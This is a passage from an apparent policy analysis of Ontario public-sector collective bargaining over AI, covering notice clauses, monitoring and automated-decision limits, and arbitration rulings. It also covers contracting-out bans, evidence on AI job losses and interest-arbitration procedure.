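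| CUPE's broader clause, which includes updates | February, when the manager decides to install the update | Give notice and information, meet the union, and complete an impact assessment before 1 March and every year after |
| Duty to report any expected AI use | January or February, once the hospital expects to use the feature | Give notice |

Under the older clause, the hospital could say in October that the software had displaced nobody, because the technologist had chosen to retire. If the hospital had laid her off instead, the union could have relied on the clause, but it might have had to prove that the software, rather than a tight budget, caused the layoff. By then the laboratory would have been using the feature for seven months.

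OPSEU's Article 12 would give the union a somewhat better argument, because it covers changes in status as well as displacement. But in February the hospital could reasonably say that nobody's status was about to change. In the autumn, the union might learn about the lost position through the agreement's separate rules on eliminating positions, but by then it would be too late to discuss how the laboratory should introduce the software.

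Under CUPE's clause, that discussion would start in February. The union could ask who is responsible if the AI sorts a cell wrongly, and how many images each technologist would have to check per hour. If the local had negotiated 90 days' notice, the hospital would have to delay the launch until May, but it would not need the union's consent unless the agreement required it. The next yearly assessment could look at how five technologists were coping, and the technology committee could take up any workload problems.

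The third clause resembles the one that OPSEU sought and the board refused. Canadian HR Reporter describes that clause as a duty to give notice whenever hospitals anticipated using AI. The third clause could apply earliest, because it would not depend on a final decision or a predicted effect on staff. But the manager would have to recognise the feature as AI, which might not be obvious if the manufacturer called it "automatic classification". Notice alone would not entitle the technologists to training or a say in the launch. The union could use the notice to request a labour-management meeting, and with 14 days' warning that meeting could still take place before 1 March.

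If the update in the example sorted cells by fixed rules, without AI, the duty to report AI would not apply, even though the effect on the technologists would be the same. CUPE's clause would still cover the update.

If a manufacturer installed an update without asking, a hospital could argue that it had not "decided to introduce" anything under Article 12. CUPE wants employers to guarantee that their technology contracts conform to the collective agreement. To comply, the hospital might have to require the manufacturer to give it advance notice of new features.

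### How broad the trigger should be

A narrow trigger can miss gradual change. The analyser might sort blood cells this year and draft laboratory reports the next, while the hospital leaves one or two positions unfilled. Each step might be too small to significantly change anyone's status, but after five years the laboratory could have half as many technologists. To use an older clause, the union would have to persuade an arbitrator to treat these steps as one technological change.

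A broad trigger can cover almost everything. If every software update required notice, a hospital with 200 programs, each updated monthly, would send 2,400 notices a year, most of them about minor repairs. Union officers could easily overlook the one about the analyser. A fixed notice period could also be dangerous if it delayed the fix for a security flaw.

A duty limited to AI would produce fewer notices, but perhaps still too many, because word processors, search engines and phones now come with AI features and a hospital expects its staff to use all of them. The hospital might instead send a single letter saying that it uses AI throughout the organization. The housekeeping case suggests that an arbitrator might reject such a general notice, but that ruling was about layoffs under different wording.

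One compromise would be to vary the employer's obligations by type of change. The annual list could include every system, while advance notice and a meeting would be required only for changes that might affect job duties, workload, pay, staffing or monitoring. The hospital could install urgent security fixes first and report them afterwards. CUPE's checklist includes most of these requirements but does not say which changes should trigger each one.

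The employer would still decide first which changes matter, because it learns about them first, and it would save time by calling a change minor. A technology committee with access to the full list could challenge that decision, though sometimes only after the system had started. For the analyser, the hospital would have to recognise in February that the update might change the technologists' workload, even though their pay and job titles would stay the same.

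## Clauses that limit monitoring and automated decisions

Under a notice clause, an employer can still use software to monitor employees or help discipline them after giving notice and holding the required meetings. CUPE's bargaining guide therefore also proposes limits that would apply no matter how well the employer had consulted. Some ban a technology or a kind of data, and others restrict what managers may do with the results.

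### What CUPE would prohibit

The broadest ban in the CUPE guide covers biometric data, emotion recognition tools, facial recognition tools and "any human behaviour manipulation tool". The guide does not define any of these terms.

Biometric data normally means measurements of the body that can identify a person, such as fingerprints. The ban would rule out a time clock that scans hands or faces. It would also stop a city from using emotion recognition software, which estimates a person's mood from their face or voice, to score how friendly its call-centre staff sound. The wording is not limited to employees' data, so if a ministry agreed to it, the union could argue that it also covered the facial recognition service the province is developing to check the public's identity.

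"Behaviour manipulation" is the hardest term to apply. It could cover a leaderboard that ranks garbage crews by speed, or an app that keeps prompting nurses to take extra shifts. It could also cover a seat-belt reminder, which few unions would want to remove. A union local would be safer naming the practices it objects to.

CUPE would also protect employees from decisions "based only on automated processing, including profiling". Profiling means using data to predict something about a person, such as their reliability. Software could not reject a vacation request or cut someone's shifts by itself, but it could recommend either to a manager. The guide also says that humans must control AI systems, but doesn't specify who or how.

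The limits on discipline go further. The employer could not use AI in any discipline or discharge, so even an AI recommendation would break the clause. It also could not use "digital data from the workplace" for either purpose, whether or not AI was involved. That would cover emails, door-card records and logs of who opened which patient's file. A hospital that caught an employee reading her ex-husband's chart could not rely on the log to discipline her, and hospitals would probably fight this restriction hardest.

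Some of the guide's monitoring rules contradict each other. One bans the employer from collecting any surveillance, electronic monitoring "or other data" from employees, while another allows it to use employee data for reasons listed in the collective agreement. A local could open with the total ban and fall back on the list of permitted reasons. If an agreement contained both, an arbitrator would have to resolve the conflict.

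Even under the fallback, employers could not sell or share employee data, and they would have to store it in Canada and destroy it after a set time. Employees could see and correct their own data.

### Explanations, human review and union messages

CUPE wants employees to get a full explanation of any decision that an AI system makes about them or that is based on their personal data. A supervisor's decision based on attendance records would require an explanation even if no software had made a recommendation.

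The right to human review is narrower because it applies only to decisions "made by an algorithm". An employer could argue that a manager made the decision and the algorithm only advised. The guide also does not cover who conducts the review, how soon, or whether the reviewer can reverse the result. A reviewer who sees only an employee's score can do little more than repeat it, so a local would want the reviewer to have the underlying data and the power to change the decision.

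These rights would matter most for decisions that fall short of discipline. An employer already has to justify a suspension if the union files a grievance, but it may never have to explain why a program gave one employee fewer weekend shifts than another. Even an employer willing to explain might not know the reason if the vendor keeps the program's method secret.

A separate clause would bar the employer from "accessing and using" communications with or from the union. A manager who only read a steward's email could argue that he had accessed it but not used it. Changing "and" to "or" would remove that argument, though the local might then need an exception for automatic virus scans.

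### What Ontario's disclosure rules require

The province's *Employment Standards Act, 2000* already contains two relevant rules. Both require employers to disclose what they do, and neither limits it.

Employers with 25 or more employees must have a written policy on electronic monitoring. It must state whether they monitor employees and, if so, how, in what circumstances, and what they may use the information for. The Government of Ontario's guide gives the example of an employer that tracks delivery vehicles by GPS, partly to discipline drivers who lie about where they were.

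The rule creates no right to privacy and does not limit employers to the purposes stated in their own policies. An employer whose policy says it tracks internet use only to assess productivity can still use the records to dismiss someone for visiting inappropriate websites. Employees can complain to the labour ministry only if the employer fails to give them a copy of the policy on time.

Since 1 January 2026, employers of the same size must also disclose in public job postings whether they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants. According to the Government of Ontario's *Requirements related to publicly advertised job postings*, employers need only state that they use AI, so applicants do not learn what the software measures or how much its score counts. A corporation can be fined up to $100,000 for a first conviction.

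Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 476/24* (2024) defines AI as a machine-based system that "infers from the input it receives" to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI in hiring* described employers struggling with the breadth of this definition. According to the province's guide, how it applies depends on the facts of each case. The regulation also excludes jobs open only to existing employees, so a nurse who applies for an internal promotion has no right under this rule to know that software ranked her.

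Hospitals and cities generally have to follow both rules, but the Crown and its agencies do not, so OPSEU members in the ministries get neither disclosure. Section 3.1 of Ontario's *Employment Standards Act, 2000* binds the Crown to the Act, but a regulation exempts the Crown from much of it. No government has justified this selective coverage, according to *General Employment-Related Legislation Applicable to the Crown*, a chapter of a legal text on Ontario's public service.

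### The KVP test and the Irving decision

The KVP test, which arbitrators apply when an employer makes a rule without the union's agreement, gives unionized employees more protection. The arbitrator checks whether the rule is consistent with the collective agreement and, if so, whether it is reasonable. The rule must also be clear.

A clause like CUPE's would change the outcome at the consistency stage. If the agreement bans facial recognition, a policy that introduces it fails at that stage, however good the employer's reasons are. Without the clause, the employer can argue that its policy is reasonable.

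In *Irving Pulp & Paper Ltd. v. CEP, Local 30* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada explained how to judge whether a rule that affects privacy is reasonable. Irving ran a paper mill in Saint John, New Brunswick. In 2006, without negotiating, it introduced random breath tests for 10% of the employees in safety-sensitive jobs each year, and those it picked included Perley Day, who had not had a drink since 1979.

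The union accepted that the mill was dangerous. But the records showed only eight incidents of drinking or impairment in 15 years, and no accidents, injuries or near misses connected to alcohol. In the policy's first 22 months, nobody tested positive. The arbitration board ruled against the random tests because they would do little for safety and seriously intrude on privacy.

The court restored the board's ruling by six votes to three. The majority held that an employer can impose a rule with disciplinary consequences only if the need for it outweighs the harm to employees' privacy. A dangerous workplace counts in the employer's favour but does not justify such a rule on its own. The dissenting judges agreed that the employer needed evidence of an alcohol problem, but they thought the board should not have required a "serious" one.

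A hospital that wanted AI cameras would therefore need evidence of a problem on its own wards, because a vendor's figures on accidents prevented elsewhere would not show one.

Arbitrators also have to strike this balance anew in each case. Carolino (2026), in *Court rules in Canadian Pacific Railway's favour in drug policy case*, reports that Ontario's Divisional Court sided with Canadian Pacific Railway in a November decision. After Canada legalized cannabis, the railway barred employees in safety-critical and safety-sensitive jobs from using it within 28 days of being on duty and lowered the cutoff for saliva tests. An arbitrator had ruled for the unions, largely because earlier cases required proof of actual impairment.

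The court found this unreasonable because the arbitrator, after an 18-day hearing, should have weighed the evidence on safety against employees' privacy and their freedom to engage in lawful activities off duty. It sent the case back to him. A union that gets an AI camera removed from one workplace may therefore need new evidence, and perhaps another long hearing, to challenge the same camera elsewhere. A clause banning the camera would avoid much of that work.

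### Employers' reasons and recent rulings

HR Insider's *Watching Out For Privacy* describes a 2024 case involving Rehn Enterprises, a British Columbia forestry company whose tree fallers spent two to three paid hours a day travelling in company vehicles. In February 2023, the company installed cameras that continuously recorded the road and the inside of the vehicle, with sound and GPS data. An AI program sent alerts about speeding, phone use, unfastened seat belts and other events, and company staff then decided whether to coach or discipline the employee. The company gave safety as its reason for the system.

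The United Steelworkers objected mainly to the cameras and microphones that recorded the people inside the vehicles. It did not object to the GPS or to filming the road while the vehicles were moving.

Arbitrator Jacquie de Aguayo considered whether the safety concern was genuine, whether the cameras were directly linked to it, how the company used them, and whether there were alternatives. She accepted that driving on logging roads was risky but found no evidence of an unusual risk at this company. The AI program sent frequent alerts, some of them false. An alert might also show an employee vaping, which the company could then investigate even though it had nothing to do with safety.

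She found that the inward-facing cameras served mainly to let employees know they were being watched and to help investigate misconduct. She ordered the company to turn them off, delete stored footage and pay each employee $4,000. The union won these remedies without an AI clause. But the ruling does not bind Ontario arbitrators, and it relied partly on a British Columbia privacy statute that covers private organizations.

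Standing's *Somebody's Watching Them* describes a 2023 award that rejected a union's challenge to surveillance cameras at a grocery warehouse with about 350 employees.

The electricity company Hydro One argued mainly on security grounds for screening existing employees as well as new hires. The screening included credit checks for people with access to important parts of its business software. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Extraordinary waiver of privacy*, the company said its program had blocked 41 candidates since 2018, including at least five high-risk ones linked to Chinese and Russian state actors.

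Those figures concerned people applying for jobs. The arbitrator found no evidence of a problem among existing members of the Power Workers' Union that justified screening them all, and he struck down the policy for them. The award, published by the Ontario Ministry of Labour (2026), is dated 29 January 2026, three years after the January 2023 grievance.

Employers in health and social services also have to protect confidential records. Rideauwood Addiction and Family Services, a treatment centre in Ottawa, relied on this duty when OPSEU challenged the electronic monitoring policy the centre had written to comply with the provincial rule. Lancaster House's *Some aspects of employer’s electronic monitoring policy were reasonable, others not* describes the December 2024 ruling. The policy covered phone records, email, apps and web browsing, which OPSEU argued let the centre look at private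 information without a clear business purpose. The centre replied that employees could keep messages private by using their own phones and data plans.

Arbitrator Randi Abramsky largely accepted the centre's position on calls, texts and email. The centre could log calls on its network, but had to tell staff if it recorded what they said. It also had to explain more clearly when it would look at personal emails. Abramsky found its monitoring of web browsing unreasonable because it never stopped, even though employees were allowed to use their work laptops personally after hours.

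Part of her reasoning could make the provincial disclosure rule less useful to unions. She found that employees had a lower expectation of privacy in their calls and texts because the policy had told them about the monitoring. She also suggested that the centre could ban personal use of its laptops, which would solve the legal problem by taking a freedom away from staff. Under her ruling, an employee who emails her steward over the office Wi-Fi risks having the employer see the email. CUPE's clause on union communications would prevent that.

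Some public employees can also rely on the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects people from unreasonable searches by government. A principal at the York Region school board read two teachers' private communications on a board laptop. According to Law360, the board put written reprimands on their files for three years, and an arbitrator upheld the discipline. In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed that the Charter protects teachers in Ontario's public school boards and that the arbitrator should have applied it.

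In July 2026 an arbitrator found that random drug testing at the Toronto Transit Commission violated the Charter (Wilson, 2026, *Random drug testing at TTC violates Charter*). Ministry employees clearly work for government, but a hospital union might first have to prove that the Charter applies to its employer.

CUPE objects to monitoring both on privacy grounds and because of what employers can do with the data. In a submission to a Senate committee, summarised in Policy Options, the union said employers can turn workplace data into profiles and predictions, then use them to assign tasks, set pay and dismiss people. CUPE says the tools that do this can also speed up work and increase anxiety. An employer that collects data for a good reason, such as safety, can still use it later for something else, so unions want limits on use as well as collection.

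### Three hard cases

These cases are invented, and each assumes that the agreement contains CUPE's wording.

If a hospital put a fingerprint reader on its drug store-room door after opioids went missing, the ban on biometric data would apply, as it has no exception for security. The hospital might argue that it collects nothing, because the reader would convert each print into a code and store the code on the employee's own card. But the clause also forbids "using" biometric data, and the reader would do that each time it opened the door.

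The main dispute would probably come in bargaining, where the hospital would ask for an exception. It could argue that a borrowed card or shared password does not prove who entered. The union could propose a card with a personal code, or a rule that two employees must enter together. Without the clause, the hospital would have a fairly strong case under *Irving*, since missing opioids are evidence of a problem. The two sides might settle on an exception for controlled drugs if the hospital agrees never to use the reader to check attendance.

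If a city's software assigns shifts to 300 recreation workers and a manager has approved every schedule unchanged for a year, whether the clause applies depends on the word "only". The city would say that a person makes the final decision, while the union would say that the manager's approval is a formality and the software decides.

An arbitrator would probably ask whether the manager had the time, information and authority to change a schedule. The manager's approval of every schedule helps the union's case but does not prove it, because the schedules may have been good. The right to an explanation is easier to use here. If the program relies on workers' availability and past attendance, the schedule is based on personal data, so a worker who loses her Saturday shifts can ask why, even if the manager made the decision. The local could strengthen the main clause by requiring the manager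 to check each schedule and letting workers appeal to someone else.

If a hospital installs a camera in its emergency room to protect staff from violence, and it films an orderly hitting a patient, the clause bars the hospital from using the video to discipline him because the video is digital data from the workplace. The hospital could still rely on a witness who reported the assault independently. If managers found the witness only by watching the video, the union could argue that they had used the video for discipline.

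Few hospitals would accept a rule that could keep a violent employee in his job. The union's best reply is that exceptions can grow to cover other conduct. Rehn said its cameras were for safety, but an alert could have led to an investigation of an employee for vaping. A narrower clause could let the hospital use footage of violence, since that is why it installed the camera, but bar managers from searching the recordings for lateness or long breaks.

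Without a clause, the result would depend on how the hospital got the footage and what it showed. Miller Thomson, a law firm, describes an older case in which an arbitrator admitted an Ottawa-area school board's covert surveillance even though the board had made errors in following its own policy. Lancaster House notes that in 2021 an arbitrator reinstated a reporter whom the CBC had fired over private messages on a company laptop, because the search had invaded his privacy. A visible camera in an emergency room is less intrusive than either, so the hospital could probably use the film of the assault. It would have more trouble justifying discipline if the camera had caught the orderly taking a break ten minutes too long.

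## Clauses that protect jobs and pay, and the evidence on job loss

Limits on monitoring don't stop an employer from using software to do much of its clerks' work, so CUPE's bargaining guide has separate proposals on jobs and pay. Some would keep a position filled, while others would protect only the person who holds it now, or that person's wage.

| Clause | Does it stop, delay or compensate for job loss? | Main gap |
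|---|---|---|
| Ban on contracting out | Stops the employer from moving work to an outside business | May not cover software the employer runs itself |
| Minimum staffing | Stops total numbers from falling below a floor | The employer can still eliminate particular jobs |
| No-layoff guarantee | Stops layoffs | The employer can leave vacancies unfilled |
| Redeployment and retraining | Stops loss of employment only if another job is open | Training does not create a vacancy |
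| Layoff notice and paid benefits | Notice delays the loss, and benefits partly compensate for it | The number of jobs lost can stay the same |
| Renegotiated pay | Compensates employees whose duties change | The new rate could be lower |
| New AI-related jobs in the unit | Replaces some lost positions | Displaced employees may not qualify for them |

### Staffing floors and no-layoff guarantees

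CUPE suggests that employers agree to keep "a minimum number of full-time permanent employees in the workforce". The minimum would apply whatever the reason for a cut, so the union would not have to prove that software caused it. But it would cover the workforce as a whole, so a hospital could eliminate its transcriptionists, hire the same number of porters and still comply. The hospital could also cut part-time and casual staff, who don't count toward the minimum. A local worried about particular jobs would need a separate minimum for each department or type of job.

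A no-layoff guarantee protects employees but does not preserve their positions. In the laboratory example, it would not have saved the retiring technologist's position, because the hospital laid nobody off. A minimum of six technologists would have required the hospital to replace her.

The strongest job-protection clause in CUPE's guide is a promise not to lay off any employee. A weaker clause covers only layoffs caused by technological change, so the union has to prove the cause. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Is Canadian labour ready for the AI invasion*, an article by a retired Unifor official, describes this problem in telecommunications. Since 2023, Telus has cut 11,000 Canadian jobs and Bell about 8,000, although their collective agreements contain language against layoffs caused by technological change. The companies attribute the cuts to new customer service models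 and operational efficiencies. The article does not establish how many of those jobs AI replaced.

### Retraining, redeployment and layoff rules

CUPE wants employees affected by technological change to stay in jobs covered by the collective agreement. For example, the employer could move a records clerk to the admissions desk, but it could not put her out of work or move her to a job outside the bargaining unit. This goes further than a right to training. OPSEU's hospital agreement offers up to six months of training, which helps only if the hospital has a suitable job for the employee afterwards.

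The guide also proposes five working days a year for training and professional development, on work time and at the employer's expense. That may be enough time to learn a new program, but it is not enough to retrain a transcriptionist as a laboratory technologist.

The Alberta health workers' union HSAA has an agreement that requires talks before the employer contracts out work. The union proposes alternatives in writing, and during the notice period the two sides discuss how to keep as many regular employees as possible, including through retraining or redeployment. The talks may save some jobs, but they do not give the union a veto.

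If layoffs go ahead, CUPE wants advance notice, layoffs in reverse order of seniority, and employer-paid benefits during the layoff. Notice gives employees time to look for other work. The seniority rule puts most of the risk on recent hires and doesn't limit the number of layoffs. Paid benefits compensate employees a little and make each layoff more expensive, which might persuade an employer to wait for retirements instead.

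### Pay for changed jobs, and new jobs in the unit

AI may change more jobs than it eliminates. CUPE wants the employer to negotiate the pay rate whenever it creates a position, the duties or requirements of a classification change, or the union or an employee thinks a classification is wrong. If the union and the employer cannot agree, an arbitrator decides.

In workplaces with a formal job evaluation system, the employer would also have to write a new job description and give it to the union, which would have 30 days to object. A local would want the 30 days to start only when it receives the description.

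The pay clause could work against employees. In a hypothetical case, a medical secretary who used to type letters now corrects drafts that software produces. The union might argue that she deserves a raise because she has to catch errors in drug names and is responsible for more letters a day. The employer might reply that correcting a draft takes less skill than writing one. Either argument could succeed under the clause. CUPE's separate guarantee against reduced earnings would protect the current secretary's pay, but perhaps not the rate for the next person hired.

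If a hospital replaces eight clerks with software and two "AI quality analysts", it might keep the analysts out of the bargaining unit by placing them in a non-union technology department or calling them managers. CUPE says jobs created by AI should be in the unit, but its public guide offers no model wording and refers locals to their national representative. Keeping the analysts in the unit would give them the agreement's pay and protections, but it would not guarantee either job to any of the eight clerks unless the local also won rights to training and to apply first.

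### How bans on contracting out work

Some agreements prohibit contracting out, while others allow it on conditions, as Canadian Labour Reporter's *Contracting out?* (2013) explains. Where an agreement has no restriction, arbitrators have traditionally let employers contract out work and asked mainly whether a separate business had truly taken control of it.

Ontario hospitals have some experience with conditional clauses. The company SteriPro built a plant near Toronto to sterilize medical devices for area hospitals, many of which had unionized technicians doing that work. In an article for employers, Sargeant and Smeenk (2013) reported that virtually the same contract requirements produced "dramatically different outcomes" at different hospitals. They advised hospitals to contract out carefully and noted that good union relations could make a big difference.

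Breaking a contracting-out clause can be expensive. In May 2020 Canadian National Railway closed three repair shops in Winnipeg and contracted out their work. According to Lawyers for Employers' *Arbitration Ruling Orders CN to Reinvest in Transcona Wheel Shop*, an arbitrator found that the railway had failed to notify members properly or consult the union first, and ordered it to reinvest in the wheel shop. A hospital that replaced a department with an AI service could face a similar order years later, although an arbitrator might award only lost wages.

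### Whether software counts as a contractor

CUPE's guide tells locals that a ban on contracting out can protect their work if the employer tries to "contract out" that work to AI systems. Canadian HR Reporter described the ban more broadly as a way to stop employers from handing work over to AI. But an employer can hand work to software without contracting it out to anyone, and CUPE's model clause does not mention AI or software. It forbids the employer to contract out bargaining-unit work, "in whole or in part", to "any other plant, person, company, or non-unit employee".

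Suppose a city installs a program on its own servers to sort residents' complaints, a job its clerks used to do. The city has a strong argument that the ban on contracting out does not apply. Software is not a legal person, a company or an employee, and "any other plant" most naturally means another workplace. The city has also kept control of the work, which does not fit the traditional idea of contracting out.

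The rest of the agreement would probably support the city's case too. If a technological change clause sets out what happens when new equipment displaces employees, the parties must have expected that the employer could introduce such equipment. That clause would rarely apply if the contracting-out ban covered all automation. Such a ban might also prevent the city from buying better spreadsheet software, since the software would do part of a clerk's work.

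The union could answer that the ban is meant to keep work in the unit, and that "in whole or in part" calls for a broad reading. If a manager now enters the complaints, corrects the categories and sends them to departments, the union's best argument is probably that a "non-unit employee" is using software to do the clerks' work. The city would reply that it has not contracted anything out to its own manager. But the model text includes non-unit employees, and the union could argue that those words would mean little if they did not cover people already on the employer's payroll.

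That argument weakens as the software becomes more capable. If the program sorts and sends every complaint without help, the union cannot show that anyone outside the unit has taken over the work.

If the arbitrator finds the words ambiguous, what the parties said in bargaining could matter. A union would have a stronger case if it had told the employer that the ban was meant to cover AI, and the employer had not objected, than if it relied on CUPE's published guide. Its case would be weaker if it had asked for the words "or automated system" and then dropped them.

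When the employer buys the service from a vendor, the vendor is a "company", so the dispute is over whether the employer has contracted out the work or only bought a tool. A hospital that buys an X-ray machine has not contracted out radiography to the manufacturer, because its own staff still take the images.

When a vendor delivers finished notes, a union can find good support in the ruling against the hospital that replaced its medical transcriptionists with an outside company. The ruling does not settle whether a hospital can use the same software itself, because the work would not then go to an outside company.

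Many AI products fall between these two situations. A hospital might send recordings to a vendor's servers, receive draft notes and have its own staff correct them. The union could argue that the vendor now writes the notes, especially if the hospital pays for each one and the vendor guarantees their quality. The hospital could argue that it pays for access to software, that its staff decide what goes into the patient's file, and that the location of the servers is irrelevant.

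The union would not need a formal outsourcing agreement to show that work had been contracted out. Canadian Labour Reporter's *No relief employees allowed on night shift* (2015) describes a North Bay hospital that used a security firm's employees to relieve switchboard staff at night. The arbitrator found that the hospital had contracted out the work even without a formal agreement to do so. In that case, though, another company's employees answered the calls.

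A ruling against Shell Canada shows that unions sometimes have another way to protect jobs. Shell brought in an agency worker for a tank farm job without posting a vacancy. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Hiring outside contractor to perform bargaining unit work not allowed*, the arbitrator treated this as contracting in, where an outsider works inside the employer's operation, and still found that Shell could not do it. In-house software seems somewhat similar, but it does not fill a vacancy that a union member could have applied for.

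Slaw's *Decision Clarifies Contracting Out and Contracting In* explains that the arbitrator has to start with the wording of the agreement. Under CUPE's wording, buying a finished service from a vendor would probably break the ban, but using a program that the employer runs itself probably would not. Whether a cloud service breaks the ban would depend on how much of the work the vendor controls.

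The wording used at Toronto Western Hospital allows contracting out only if the contractor hires the displaced employees. A software vendor may have no jobs for hospital clerks, so the hospital might be unable to meet this condition if an arbitrator decided that the vendor's service counted as contracting out.

A local that wants certainty could extend the ban to work that the employer transfers to "an automated system, whoever operates it". Employers would resist this because it could cover almost any software upgrade. Limiting the ban to transfers that cause a layoff or eliminate a position would answer part of that objection.

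### The claim that more than a million jobs could be at risk

Summarizing the October 2026 news report, Torontovka wrote that the Ontario New Democrats believe more than a million jobs could be at risk if AI is fully adopted in the public sector. A year earlier, in a release calling for AI safety research grants, the Ontario NDP (2025) wrote of a growing fear that, without strong regulation, AI could threaten 1.1 million public-sector jobs across Canada.

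The party cited no source in its release, but the number matches one in a report published two months earlier by the Dais, a policy institute at Toronto Metropolitan University. In that report, *Adoption Ready?*, Dobbs, Li and colleagues (2025) counted just over 1.1 million workers in Canada's federal, provincial, territorial and municipal governments. If the party took its number from this report, it presented the size of the whole workforce as the number of jobs under threat.

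The Dais researchers used the 2021 census and gave each of more than 500 occupations two scores. The first, exposure, estimates how likely people in the occupation are to deal with AI in their daily work, based on progress in ten kinds of AI application, including translation, speech recognition and strategy games. The second, complementarity, estimates whether AI is more likely to help with the occupation's tasks or to replace them. The researchers did not predict how many jobs AI would eliminate.

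| Workforce | High exposure, AI more likely to replace tasks | High exposure, AI more likely to assist | Low exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | 58% | 28% | 14% |
| Provincial and territorial | 52% | 31% | 16% |
| Municipal | 31% | 20% | 48% |
| All three levels | 49% | 25% | 27% |
| All Canadian workers | 29% | 27% | 43% |

The column on replacing tasks is the closest to the party's claim. It covers about 517,000 government workers, less than half of 1.1 million, and nearly half of those 517,000 work for the federal government. Even this figure is not an estimate of job losses. It includes administrative assistants, for example, because AI could do some of their tasks, but their employers may still need them for the others or may give them more work of a different kind.

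The difference between the provincial and municipal figures matters for bargaining. Provincial offices employ many people in finance and administration, while cities have more firefighters, police officers and landscapers. A union local for city clerks has more reason to ask for a staffing floor than one for outdoor workers. The study provides little evidence about OPSEU's hospital members, because it counts only about 331,000 provincial and territorial workers in all of Canada, too few to include most hospital staff.

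Its data also predate ChatGPT and today's more capable systems. Repeating the study now could produce higher exposure scores, but they still would not measure how many positions employers have cut.

CUPE's *Submission to the Social Affairs, Science and Technology Committee* (2026) similarly cites Statistics Canada researchers, who estimated that AI will probably transform or eliminate the jobs of 31% of workers and that another 29% will probably work alongside AI. These shares are close to those the Dais found for the whole workforce. The 31% figure combines two outcomes that call for different clauses, since a secretary whose duties change needs pay protection and one whose job disappears needs another job.

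### What Canadian evidence shows about jobs lost

There is much less evidence of actual losses. Statistics Canada (2026) reported that about 12% of Canadian businesses had used AI in the 12 months before the second quarter of 2025. Around 6% of those businesses said they had reduced employment because of it, which is fewer than one in 100 of all Canadian businesses. These figures count businesses, not jobs, so a company that cut a thousand positions counts the same as one that cut a single position.

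Employment data are consistent with this. From November 2022, when ChatGPT became available, to December 2025, employment in Canada generally grew both in jobs highly exposed to AI and in other jobs. Growth was weaker among younger and less educated employees. Employment in programming and similar occupations grew about as fast as in other occupations, but the growth was concentrated among workers aged 30 to 49. This does not prove that AI held back younger workers, because employers also hire fewer beginners when the economy slows.

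The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives article urges unions to fight for stronger AI rules but accepts that AI has not yet caused large-scale job losses in Canada. It also cites a January 2026 forecast by Signal 49, formerly the Conference Board of Canada, that there could be up to 555,000 fewer jobs in 2030 than there would have been without AI automation. That gap could include jobs that employers never create, not only layoffs. The article calls the forecast an outlier and says it may be overstated.

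These figures are not enough to predict what will happen in Ontario's public sector. CUPE notes that Statistics Canada does not collect data on AI use by public employers. The employment data also leave out the past year, during which AI systems have become considerably more capable.

CUPE's submission says its members are already losing jobs to AI, including closed captioners at TV stations, medical transcriptionists, hospital dispatch workers and food-service workers in long-term care. It gives no numbers, employers or dates, so a local could use the list to decide where to look for losses, but not to judge how common they are. It also does not explain how AI replaced the food-service workers, whose work is largely physical.

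Morrison (2025), in *Some government jobs will be cut as Ottawa adopts AI*, reported that Stephen Burt, the federal government's chief data officer, predicted AI would lead to "some" job cuts in the public service, with effects that would vary widely between jobs. Another version of the story, The Canadian Press' *Some public service jobs will be cut as Ottawa adopts AI* (2025), includes a response from a union leader, who was willing to see AI take over "mundane tasks" but worried that it would eliminate human judgment and jobs.

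### The employers' case for flexibility

Public employers argue that AI lets them provide more service with the staff they have. The Government of Canada's *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027* reports that models that identify eligible applicants have sped up more than 7 million routine cases, leaving officers more time for complex ones. If the extra capacity goes into shorter queues, nobody has to lose a job. An employer could still object to a contract that prevents it from moving positions to where the public needs them most. For example, a city with too many permit clerks and too few paramedics would not want to guarantee the number of clerks.

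The British Columbia employers' objection that AI is moving too fast, which Phan Nay reported, is another reason to refuse a staffing guarantee. It has some force, because an employer that fixes its staff numbers for three years has to guess how much work there will be. Unions can use the same uncertainty to argue for a guarantee, since employees face it too and are less able to absorb the losses from a wrong guess.

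The cost depends heavily on which guarantee the employer gives. In an invented example, a city has 300 clerks, each costing $80,000 a year in pay and benefits, and new software reduces the number it needs to 240.

- A floor of 300 clerks would cost the city $4.8 million a year for as long as it lasted, unless the city found other useful work for the 60 extra clerks.
- A no-layoff guarantee would cost less if 20 clerks left each year. The surplus would disappear after three years, at a total cost of about $7.2 million, and less if some clerks moved into vacancies elsewhere in the city.

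Immediate layoffs would avoid most of these costs, but the city would owe severance and lose experienced people. It would also have trouble if the software did not work as promised, because someone needs time to catch errors like those the auditor found in AI-written medical notes. With a floor, the city pays for that time even when the software works well, so it would probably concede a no-layoff guarantee first.

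## How arbitrators decide on new clauses, and the August 2026 hospital ruling

Unlike a city that rejects a job guarantee, a hospital that rejects an AI clause does not have to consider whether its workers will strike. The union has to persuade an interest arbitration board instead. OPSEU tried this in 2026 and lost. Two other recent awards, one for hospital nurses and one for nursing-home staff, help explain the result because they describe in more detail how boards treat requests for new clauses.

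### From impasse to award

Under HLDAA, arbitration starts after a conciliation officer fails to bring the parties to an agreement. The labour minister notifies both sides in writing. Each side then has seven days to name a member of the arbitration board, or 14 if they agree to an extension, and the two members have ten days to choose a chair.

The Act bars anyone with a financial stake in the dispute, or who has acted for either party in the previous six months, from serving on the arbitration board. It describes each of the two nominees as representing a party's point of view, so they aren't expected to be neutral. Each party pays its own nominee and half the cost of the chair.

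The parties usually file long written briefs before the hearing, with their proposals, the reasons for them and comparisons with other workplaces. At the hearing, their lawyers argue the main points and can call witnesses. The board sets its own procedure but must give both sides a full opportunity to present evidence. Its three members then discuss the case in private, in what arbitrators call "executive sessions", where each side's nominee can still argue for that side.

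The Act gives a board 90 days from the appointment of its last member to decide, though the parties can extend the deadline. OPSEU's case took longer. The board held hearings in March 2026, met privately between May and July, and issued its award on 17 August.

The board rules only on what the parties have not settled. After the ruling, the parties have five days, or longer if they agree, to write up and sign the new agreement. If one side refuses to sign, the agreement takes effect anyway. The freeze on working conditions lasts until the new agreement is in place, because a strike by hospital workers never becomes legal.

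An awarded agreement can't run for more than two years after the previous one expired unless the parties agree to a longer term. This limits how long an unfavourable award binds a union. OPSEU's new hospital agreement had less than eight months left when the board issued it.

### The statutory criteria and the principles arbitrators add

HLDAA tells boards to consider every factor they find relevant, including five that it lists:

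1. the employer's ability to pay, given its fiscal situation;
2. how far services might have to shrink because of the award, if funding and taxes do not rise;
3. the economic situation in Ontario and in the hospital's municipality;
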